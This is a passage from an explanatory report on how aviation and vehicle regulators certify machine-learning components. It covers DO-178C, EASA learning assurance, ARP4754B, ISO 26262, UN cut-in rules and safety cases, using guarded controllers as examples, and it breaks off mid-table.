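For now EASA, the European aviation authority, keeps learned components out of the two most critical grades of aircraft equipment. The FAA, its US counterpart, has started with systems whose advice a pilot can ignore. Both are adapting a certification process designed for conventional software, in which developers submit tests, reviews and sometimes formal proofs as evidence.

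### Failure rates and assurance levels

Engineers first list what could go wrong with each system on the aircraft and the worst effect each failure could have in each phase of flight. The severity of that effect determines how often the failure is allowed to happen and which assurance level the equipment needs. The last column of the table applies the 3/p rule.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Level | Failure-free hours needed to show that rate by testing |
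|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | None |

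Bloomfield and Rushby's rough guide for level C is one in a million, which is ten times stricter than the authorities' figure. Authorities also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The rates apply to complete functions, including the hardware, and authorities don't ask for a separate failure rate for the software. Software doesn't wear out, and it fails only when a situation exposes an error that was there from the start. The assurance level therefore sets how thoroughly the developers must look for such errors. A level A program has passed the most demanding checks, but nobody has measured its failure rate.

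### From requirement to code to test

Both authorities accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, for assuring aircraft software. It sets 26 objectives for level D, 62 for level C, 69 for level B and 71 for level A. At the higher levels, people other than the developers must also check more of the work.

Suppose an aircraft has a learned autopilot, and a guard orders a climb when the aircraft is about to get too low. The developers write a requirement that the guard must command a climb within 0.2 seconds if the predicted height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. They break this down into requirements detailed enough to program from, write code for each one, and test it at heights such as 499, 500 and 501 feet. An auditor can then trace the requirements to the code to find missing functions, and trace the code back to the requirements to find code that may do something nobody asked for.

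The standard also sets how much of the code the tests must exercise. At level C, they must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The guard's rule has two conditions, so three tests are enough: one with a low height and the gear up, one with only the height changed, and one with only the gear changed. A rule that required 10 conditions at once would need 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

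### When a proof can replace a test

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some of the reviews and tests. Developers must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justify every assumption. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. SobolBox, which may rely on sampling alone, would fail that condition. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would also need an argument about rounding.

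The developers must either prove the property for the compiled program or show that the compiler preserved it. Instead of the coverage figures that tests would provide, they must show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows and no code without a purpose.

Some tests on the target computer remain compulsory. A proof could show that the guard commands a climb whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its gear up, but tests on that computer would still have to show that the guard reads the height sensor correctly and works with the aircraft's other equipment. Airbus replaced some of the A380's software tests with proofs before DO-333 existed, so replacing some tests with proofs is established practice for conventional code.

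Developers must also qualify any tool whose output they rely on without checking it. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says an AI tool may likewise need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, an unqualified language model could write the guard's proofs, as long as a qualified checker accepted every step.

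### Why a neural network defeats this system

A developer could satisfy much of DO-178C for a neural network without showing that the network works. The program that runs the network is short. One of its requirements might be "multiply the inputs by these weights and add the results", which the code does. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer noted, a single test can reach full coverage.

The trace is complete down to the weights, but nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Collins Aerospace therefore calls the traceability objectives irrelevant for these models, because no neuron or line of code represents a design choice that leads back to a specific requirement. An auditor who finds unexplained code in a conventional program can ask the developers to justify or remove it, but all of a network's learned behaviour is unexplained in this sense.

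Developers also train networks on powerful computers, using software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that moving a network to the aircraft's smaller computer can introduce subtle differences. Tests of the original network would miss them.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA proposes to assure the learning process as well as the finished code. Learning assurance, as EASA calls it, covers the planned work needed to find and correct errors in that process so that the component meets its requirements, handles new inputs and withstands disturbances. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, sets objectives for it. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it when agreeing the terms of an individual certification project.

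Conventional development follows a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, extended this to a W. Their *CoDANN II* (2021) sets out the steps. The developers write requirements for the learned component, prepare the data, train the model and verify the result, which completes the first V. They then convert the model into the version that will fly, verify that version, check the data and learning independently, and finally test against the requirements.

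The objective on generalisation asks for a "quantifiable" bound on the model's performance with new inputs. Suppose a network that recognises runways gets 2% of 10,000 independent test pictures wrong. With Hoeffding's inequality, the developers can be 99% confident that its true error rate in the same conditions is at most

0.02 + √(ln(100)/(2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5%. This is a valid bound, but far above the rates in the severity table, even before anyone converts errors per picture into failures per hour. A regulator should therefore ask how large the bound is and what the rest of the aircraft does about the remaining errors.

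The robustness objective requires developers to show that the model still works properly under small disturbances and in abnormal situations. For conversion, they must document every change between the trained model and the one used in flight, and show that none degrades its behaviour. For instance, if they round the weights to save memory, they must assess the rounded network.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues for formal methods on the grounds that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests covers a large input space. But EASA hasn't made proof compulsory. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some key objectives, but it recommends no particular method or tool. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI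 Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use, so an applicant with a proof must negotiate what it will be accepted as evidence of.

Guards fit more clearly into EASA's guidance. Issue 02 has a separate part on mitigating safety risks, and Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA expects additional safety measures when engineers can't fully understand a model's internal logic. A monitor with a conventional backup would be one such measure. EASA is also exploring run-time monitors as a means of compliance, alongside formal analysis of networks. Issue 02 adds that some applicants are returning to AI based on explicit knowledge and rules, which engineers can inspect, because of aviation's high safety standards.

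### EASA's proposals and the unfinished standard

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The rules grade AI by its authority. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human involvement. A separate scale of assurance levels, from A to E, reflects the harm a failure could do. A Level 1 system could still need a high assurance level if pilots had no other way to notice its mistakes.

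EASA described the safeguards in Halldale's trade magazine article *Navigating the Runway*. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records. A safety-related system could not keep learning in operation, so any update would have to go through a controlled process. The proposal also sets an initial limit on how critical AI systems may be. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It considers a system unsuitable if nobody can follow how it reaches its outputs, which would exclude many neural networks regardless of any guard placed around them.

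A second proposal is supposed to connect these general rules to the existing regulations for aircraft, pilots and air traffic control. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue it in 2026. EASA did not include it in the recent work it listed for the Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026. Until both the general rules and the second proposal are in force, applicants have to rely on agreements for individual projects.

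In June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. Issue 02 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. According to EASA (2026), the proposed issue adds Level 3 applications, as well as symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Reinforcement learning matters for guards because developers often use it to train controllers.

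In its guidance for early applications, EASA explicitly limits how critical learned components can be. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it as accepting only those that "do not include IDAL A or B" items. EASA attributes the difficulty to the disruptive nature of machine learning, which shifts assurance from the code to the learning. It may revise the limit as methods improve.

EUROCAE and SAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, are jointly preparing an international standard for learned components, ED-324/ARP6983, which has a similar limit. According to SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the draft covers supervised models that don't learn in service, up to level C. Its working group, which includes the authorities, hasn't agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

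Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the standard in mid-2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Its supporting information, worked use cases and analysis of reinforcement learning are planned for June 2027, so the first applicants to use the standard may have to interpret it without examples.

### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

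The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls for new certification methods only where existing ones are clearly inadequate. The agency distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and plans to approve only learned AI at first. It also wants early applications to be narrow and of low criticality.

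Collins Aerospace proposed a suitable one, a Recommended Cruise Level function that suggests the best altitude for an aircraft to fly at. A conventional algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The function has level D because it only advises the pilot, who decides whether to follow it.

Collins submitted a white paper to the FAA with three kinds of evidence. The first described the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate. The second explained where the training data came from, how Collins selected them, and which tools and settings it used for training. The third contained test results on accuracy, reliability and the other requirements for the advice.

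The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. They recorded the method in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle certification questions that its existing guidance doesn't answer. The approved paper has the project number SP06883WI-Q and applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for equipment. The network had to meet the full assurance requirements even though it was only one part of a larger program.

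Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms if the applicant supplies enough data and analysis. The case supports this for easy functions, because the conventional algorithm gives a reference answer for any test and demonstrating the failure rate associated with level D takes only about 3,000 failure-free hours. A network that detects runways at level A would have neither advantage. The low level also depends on the pilot noticing bad advice, but EASA warned the Asian and Pacific authorities that people may trust AI too much and that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

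The FAA also differs from EASA in what it examines. It is concerned that ED-324 focuses on the development process rather than the model that will fly. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence.

| Characteristic | What it could mean for the cruise-level adviser |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the network's altitudes match those in the training and test data |
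| Behaviour | What it recommends inside its operating domain, and what it does outside |
| Expected error | How far wrong its advice will typically be in service |
| Level of confidence | How sure the developers can be of that figure |
| Sensitivity | How much the advice changes if the reported wind changes slightly |
| Completeness of the data | Whether the data cover every permitted weight, altitude and temperature |

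This emphasis is better suited to a claim that a constraint holds, because a careful process can still produce a faulty model. The process still matters when the regulator can't test every relevant case, since reviewing it may show that the developers left something out of the data. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence about both the process and the model. Both authorities already accept DO-178C, and without a similar agreement on learned components, an applicant might have to certify the same system twice.

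*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, examines existing methods and run-time assurance. It recommends new standards and certification processes written for AI, which suggests that the case-by-case approach won't be enough for critical functions.

### Overarching Properties and a runway example

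The FAA and NASA are considering another basis for approving software that doesn't fit DO-178C. Under the Overarching Properties, an applicant has to argue that a product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the written definition of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what people want from it.
- **Correctness:** the product does what that definition requires in all foreseeable operating conditions.
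- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Intent corresponds to validation, and correctness to verification. At Warsaw, the A320's spoiler lock worked as its designers had specified, so the failure was one of intent. Innocuity covers behaviour beyond what was specified, which tracing code to requirements under DO-178C would normally expose.

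Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on a level A function in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The FAA published the study, but the researchers come from GE companies and the study isn't FAA policy. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after it touches down. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate perception unit. Each unit filters out abnormal images and uses a neural network to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management system compares the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

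The network was an existing one, trained on 179,327 flight-simulator pictures of one runway, all taken from a camera on the right wing and shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. On test pictures, its combined error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. These results can illustrate the method but could not support approval of a real aircraft.

The argument for intent depends on correct, complete and verifiable requirements, and on training data that suit the foreseeable conditions. For correctness, a separate data set must show that the final network meets the requirements. Innocuity was harder to show, because nobody can identify the unnecessary part of a neural network. Paul and colleagues therefore treat any network behaviour that could contribute to an accident as a failure condition, including an ordinary wrong answer to an unfamiliar picture.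 A requirement on the network or on later equipment must then address each condition.

To handle wrong answers, they required the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This wouldn't catch two units making the same mistake, which darkness could easily cause if all three ran the same network. Ten cycles may also be too long. At the training data's rate of one picture per second, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would cover about 300 metres before the announcement. A real system would probably run much faster, but the requirement needs a limit in seconds. It also has to specify what the aircraft does next, since one version of the system has no human supervisor to respond.

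Paul and colleagues present the redundancy as a simple illustration and leave several of these problems open. They accept that it is hard to prove a list of failure conditions is complete. They also ask how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to tell whether data represent a complex environment, and how to define an abnormal picture. The study shows what an applicant would have to argue at level A, but evidence for several of the steps doesn't exist yet.

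### When a guard lowers the required level

Ordinary aviation rules let developers assign some components a lower level because of the system's architecture. ARP4754B, the standard for developing aircraft systems, allows this when a catastrophe would require errors in two or more independent components. Developers can give one component level A and the others a level no lower than C, or give two components level B. A component still needs a higher level if its own failure would be serious enough to require one.

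The guard could have level A and the learned autopilot level C if the autopilot can fly the aircraft into the ground only when the guard also fails, and if losing the autopilot would be no worse than a major failure. The two must be independent in both function and development. If both used the same faulty height estimate, one error could defeat them together, and the autopilot couldn't have the lower level. DO-178C similarly gives a monitor the level of the worst failure it protects against, and requires the monitor to detect the failures that could cause that outcome.

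The authorities are more cautious when the component is learned. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction "simply because an ML component is a subset of a larger system", and requires the full rigour of the component's assigned level. This could mean that ARP4754B can still assign level C to the guarded autopilot, but developers can't then assign its parts a lower level. Under a stricter interpretation, the guard wouldn't count and the autopilot would stay at level A, where EASA currently excludes learned components. The reference to an assigned level favours the first interpretation. An applicant should get EASA's answer in writing before building the aircraft.

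Even on the first interpretation, adding more neural networks can't bring the runway system within EASA's limits. ARP4754B requires at least one component at level A or two at level B when a failure could be catastrophic, and EASA doesn't yet accept learned components at those levels. The system would need a conventional component at level A, such as a guard that checks the aircraft's position against the radio beam that many airports provide for landing.

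## What evidence do vehicle regulators accept?

In the EU, a manufacturer must convince an authority to approve a type of car before selling it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, so they need rules exact enough that they can check their own compliance. The US regulator investigates defects once the cars are on the road.

Manufacturers also follow standards for finding and controlling hazards. Neither the EU nor the United States makes the main ones compulsory, but a manufacturer can offer its compliance with them as evidence of careful work.

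The rules also depend on whether the driver must watch the road. Under the UN rules on driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, drivers "always remain responsible" and must monitor the road at all times. Much stricter rules apply if the cruise controller is part of a system that drives while the person behind the wheel reads.

### The voluntary standards

| Standard | Question for the engineers | Example in the cruise controller |
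|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, functional safety | What if something fails? | A memory error makes the guard skip a command to brake |
| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) | What if nothing fails and the car is still dangerous? | The road is wet and the guard's gap is too short |
| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and AI | What extra work does a learned component need? | The training data include few motorcycles at night |
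| UL 4600, autonomous products | Does the argument for the whole vehicle hold together? | The proof assumes good brakes, but nobody checks them after a repair |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity (S) runs from 1 to 3, exposure to situations where the fault would be dangerous (E) from 1 to 4, and the difficulty of avoiding harm (C) from 1 to 3. The standard's table for setting the assurance level amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

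Suppose a fault makes the car accelerate towards the one ahead on a motorway. The injuries could be fatal (S3) and the situation is common (E4). If an attentive driver could usually brake in time (C2), the total is 9 and the level is C. If nobody is watching (C3), the level rises to D. At ASIL D, the usual target is for random hardware failures to defeat the safety function less than once in 100 million hours. This is ten times less strict than aviation's figure for catastrophic failures. As in aviation, the software is not assigned a failure rate.

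ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a requirement between independent parts. An ASIL D requirement can become two at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D with the other part under ordinary quality management. The last option suits the cruise controller because the guard can enforce the gap alone. The learned controller would then need no safety grade for this requirement, whereas a guarded autopilot would stay at level C or higher under aviation's ARP4754B.

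As in aviation, the two parts must be independent. If the guard and the controller use the same radar, then the radar, its software and any neural network that estimates the gap must also meet level D. Splitting the requirement doesn't relax the target for random hardware failures.

ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software at levels C and D and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. It "highly recommends" tests based on the requirements at every level. An assessor would therefore welcome a proof about the guard but still expect tests.

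SOTIF covers cases these measures miss, such as the wet road, where the car crashes even though the guard, radar and brakes all work as designed. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Engineers list the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, then change the design or narrow the operating domain. They must also look for dangerous situations nobody has thought of, and the manufacturer must justify its own target for the remaining risk. SOTIF is therefore the more relevant standard for a wrong braking figure, and ISO 26262 for a guard that fails to run.

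ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for the learned parts, including safety requirements for a model, the quality of its data and monitoring after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full ISO standard. UL 4600, whose principal author was Koopman, requires an independently assessed safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists many topics that the case must cover or give a reason for omitting, but sets no minimum level of driving performance.

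### A collision rule written into law

UN Regulation No. 157 contains a constraint exact enough to prove. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the driver does something else, though the driver must take over on request. Its cut-in rule applies when a slower vehicle moves into the lane ahead. In the version published in 2021, the car must avoid a collision if

T > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35.

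Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, and T is the time in seconds until the vehicles would touch at that speed. The car measures T when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The rule assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

The formula comes from the distance needed to brake. Braking at 6 m/s² takes v²/(2 × 6) metres to remove a closing speed of v, and the gap shrinks by another 0.35v metres before the brakes take effect. Dividing the total distance by v gives the time.

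| Closing speed | The car must avoid a collision if T exceeds | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |

The cruise controller's guard might not comply. Suppose the car is doing 60 km/h and a van doing 30 km/h cuts in just over 8.7 m ahead. The gap formula requires about 46 m at these speeds, because it allows for the van braking hard and assumes the car has weaker brakes. The car is therefore outside X, the set of situations the guard's proof covers, but the law still requires it to miss the van. If the car keeps accelerating for half a second and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the van while going about 29 km/h faster. The developers need a second theorem that starts from a cut-in and assumes stronger braking and a shorter delay.

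The legal rule has no term for the road surface. On a surface where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the car needs 14.5 m instead of 8.7 m. For closer cut-ins and other situations without a formula, the regulation requires the system to reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could, which is much harder to turn into a theorem.

The manufacturer demonstrates compliance in two ways, according to the regulation's text on Lexploria, a legal research site. Under Annex 4, a technical service (a testing body that works for the approval authority) inspects the manufacturer's safety approach, especially for conditions that the tests don't cover. Under Annex 5, the car has to pass physical tests, including cut-ins at different distances and speeds, some of which make a collision unavoidable. A proof could support the Annex 4 inspection but couldn't replace the physical tests.

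### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving. It adopted two because countries belong to different agreements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the texts the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
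|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958, whose members recognise each other's approvals | 1998, which also includes the United States |
| How it takes effect | Authorities approve vehicles under it | Each country works it into its own law |
| Status in early December 2026 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Established by the June vote |

Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. A formal notice dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). Connected Automated Driving expected it to take effect about a month after adoption. The notice still prints the number 185 in square brackets.

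The GTR binds manufacturers only where a country adopts it. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should start its national process after the vote, and a country that can't adopt the text must explain why in writing. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the United States.)

Both texts apply to systems that can drive without supervision, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the texts don't prescribe a fixed set of test procedures. The manufacturer needs a safety management system for the company and a safety case for each driving feature.

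Authorities audit the safety management system, which consists of the company's procedures for making safety decisions, training staff and passing on information about risks. The audit helps to show whether the company would notice a mistake in the guard's braking figure, but not whether the figure is right.

The safety case, which Sidley calls the draft GTR's "center of gravity", has to address the figure itself. It must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer has to support it with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. For the cruise controller, simulation could cover thousands of cut-ins, track tests could measure braking on a wet surface, and road driving could reveal situations missing from both.

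Simulated results count only if the manufacturer can show that its simulator is credible. A late amendment to the GTR, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. The amendment addresses the difference between simulated and real failure rates but sets no maximum for it. Authorities can also demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests. For example, they could take the simulated cut-ins that came closest to a collision and repeat them on a track.

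After release, manufacturers must notify authorities of critical occurrences promptly, report serious ones in detail soon afterwards and submit regular reports on wider trends. The amended GTR also requires images to be recorded for seven seconds before and after an event. A recording of that length would probably have shown the Cruise taxi dragging the pedestrian, which the company's first written report left out.

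The GTR also changes what a driving system may do after a crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers and suppliers, quotes a requirement to remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent". With that rule in its software, the Cruise taxi would have stayed where it was as long as it recognised the collision, even if it mistook the type of impact. The Alliance objects that such agents may take a long time to arrive in some places. The rule also replaces one danger with another, because a car waiting in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. That danger is probably smaller in a city than on a motorway.

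### Where a guard or a proof would fit

One amended paragraph of the GTR directly requires architectural evidence. The manufacturer must describe how the driving feature responds to failures, including by fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems or removing automated functions. The cruise controller's developers could describe their guard in that response, but an assessor would still need an estimate of how often redundant channels fail together.

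According to Sidley's account, the draft GTR mandates no particular technology. A manufacturer can therefore use a formal proof to support a claim in the safety case, and has to explain what the proof contributes. For example, the proof could cover the gap rule for every speed in the operating domain, while tests measure the delay and braking assumed in the rule. The rules require all three kinds of testing, so developers would still have to test-drive the car even if they had a complete proof of the guard.

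Draft guidance on both texts should make assessments more consistent. The UN forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The draft accepts both models of a reference driver and approaches based on how the car behaves for the comparison with a human driver, and "no single approach is presumed better", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Developers could base part of their case on a formal gap rule, but two manufacturers could also use different benchmarks and both claim to match a careful driver, so buyers and regulators couldn't compare their claims directly.

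In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom points out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. An authority could therefore approve a car without a clear method for checking one of the requirements the car must meet.

In the same month, Japan proposed examining end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan's concerns include how opaque the model's decisions are and how hard it is to trace the cause of an accident. These systems also make a guard harder to build. A conventional design produces a list of nearby objects that the guard can check, but an end-to-end model may output only steering and acceleration. The guard then needs its own way to measure the gap, which costs more but makes the guard more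 independent.

The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system, meaning audited company procedures for data, training and model changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid a new approval each time a manufacturer updates a model. Skipping a new approval is reasonable for the gap constraint if the guard stays the same. Without a guard, a good training procedure is weak evidence of how the new model will drive.

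The United Kingdom and its approval authority have also considered approving a driving system as a separate unit, which a supplier could then sell to several carmakers. This would avoid repeated assessments, but they warn that legal responsibility could be unclear and that suppliers could withhold information. The cruise controller's guard, for example, relies on braking of at least 4 m/s², which depends on the car's brakes and tyres. A separate approval would have to state that figure as a condition, and each carmaker would have to prove that its cars meet it.

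UN regulators have kept some requirements outside the safety case. In January 2026 the working party on automated vehicles dropped a provision that would have let manufacturers demonstrate braking stability through the safety case instead of under the existing braking rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The decision keeps an established check on braking performance, which is one of the guard's main assumptions.

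### Approval in the EU

The EU approves fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. According to its recitals, driving systems are too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone. The manufacturer must also provide documentation showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must have a safety management system. The EU adopted these requirements four years before the UN adopted its rules.

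Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type in the EU each year. In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to register unlimited numbers of cars that can park themselves (automated valet parking). It describes this as the first use case to leave the small-series limit, and it also adapts several definitions to the developing UN rules. Regulation 185 covers only the driving system, so a manufacturer will still need EU approval for the whole vehicle.

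The parking rules require the car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that are in its path, crossing it or cutting in. The Commission can demand this partly because speeds are low. The limit is 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a lower limit where the car park requires it.

Even so, speed alone can make the constraint impossible to meet. With the delay and braking from the cut-in rule, a car doing 30 km/h needs 8.7 m to stop. If a child could step out from between parked cars 2 m ahead, the car would have to be going slower than about 12 km/h to stop in time. A developer who wants to prove the constraint must therefore limit the car's speed wherever the view is short, which a guard can easily enforce.

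The tests allow the manufacturer more freedom than the constraint does, because the manufacturer specifies the test object. This "smallest relevant object" is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place it in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or on a ramp, and the car must stop each time. If the system can't detect a crawling toddler, the manufacturer could specify a larger object and pass, although hitting the toddler would still violate the constraint.

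The approval authority can prevent this, because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can require extra scenarios. It should use that power here and also ask for repeated runs. Eight successful stops support only the claim that the failure rate is below 31%, by the exact formula behind the 3/p rule, even if the positions were a random sample of real use.

### Self-certification in the United States

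In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards without waiting for NHTSA's approval. NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a violation or a safety defect. By law, the standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell whether its car complies.

That requirement suits a formula like the cut-in rule much better than a safety case. Two engineers who measure the same cut-in should agree on whether the car had to avoid it, but they may disagree on whether an argument of several hundred pages is convincing. In Europe an authority can settle such a disagreement before approval. In the United States no one has that role, so NHTSA would have to create it or use safety cases for some other purpose.

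NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it opened a consultation on possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, simulation and in-service monitoring. Comments are due by 31 July 2027. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. A regulator can learn from those reports how a constraint fails, but usually only after a crash.

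### Safety cases or pass-or-fail tests

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March 2026 that the UN texts depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and reports from service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The main reason is that a driverless car meets far more situations than any list of tests could include, and a manufacturer that knows the list can tune its car to pass.

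In its comments to NHTSA, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, welcomed the rules' technological neutrality. This neutrality helps developers with unusual architectures because no test assumes a particular sensor or design.

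The carmakers' Alliance supported adopting the GTR but objected that "competent and careful human driver" has no measurable baseline, and that nobody can meet an absolute ban on causing collisions, because some road users are hidden and braking has limits. It would prefer objective measures for specific scenarios. The cut-in rule shows that this is possible. It requires the car to avoid a collision only when there is physically enough room to do so, and it applies only when the other vehicle behaves in specified ways.

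The Alliance also opposes detailed rules on manufacturers' internal processes, including the qualifications of staff who run simulations, and doubts that outside reviewers would remove the subjectivity. These arguments are weaker, because a regulator who accepts a simulated failure rate has to trust the people and tools that produced it, and an outside review can at least find errors the company missed.

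Consumer Reports (2026), an independent consumer organisation, considers outside review of safety cases essential. It warns that without such review, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its car is safe enough. It also wants companies to report how far their systems have driven, because a crash count means little without the mileage.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a similar feature of the draft EU rules. It argues that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should demonstrate that they meet it, so that a manufacturer can't choose a lenient target. ETSC also criticised the draft for requirements without matching tests, the kind of problem the United Kingdom later found in Regulation 185.

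Mutual recognition makes these disputes more important. Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive an approval need the same competence as those that grant it, and the United Kingdom explained that the requirement applies only to the granting authority. A manufacturer could therefore seek approval from the authority that examines safety cases least strictly, and other countries would have to rely on its judgement. A fixed formula leaves much less room for authorities to differ in strictness.

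Reports from vehicles in service could eventually supply better targets. In October the European Commission presented research on warning signs in a US data set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Ranking by distance to the vehicle ahead would rate a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Ranking by time to collision would do so 83.2% of the time. Neither measure is accurate enough to predict an individual crash, since most warnings would be false alarms. But the result supports collecting data on short following distances across a fleet, which would show regulators that a guard was failing before the failures caused many crashes.

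The UN drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments to its texts. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology". More formulas like the cut-in rule would be useful for hazards that engineers can describe exactly. The safety case would then have to justify each formula's assumptions and cover the hazards without a formula.

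## What should a regulator require before accepting the claim?

The cruise controller's developers can support their claim with the car's structure, test results and a proof. Each of these leaves some ways for the constraint to fail.

| Remaining risk | Architecture | Testing | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification is wrong | Misses it: the guard enforces whatever rule it contains | Partly covers it: road tests can expose crashes that the rule allows | Misses it: the theorem is about the rule as written |
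| The car misperceives the road | Partly covers it: a second sensor catches errors that the first doesn't share | Partly covers it: tests measure common errors but not very rare ones | Partly covers it: the theorem can allow for errors up to a stated size |
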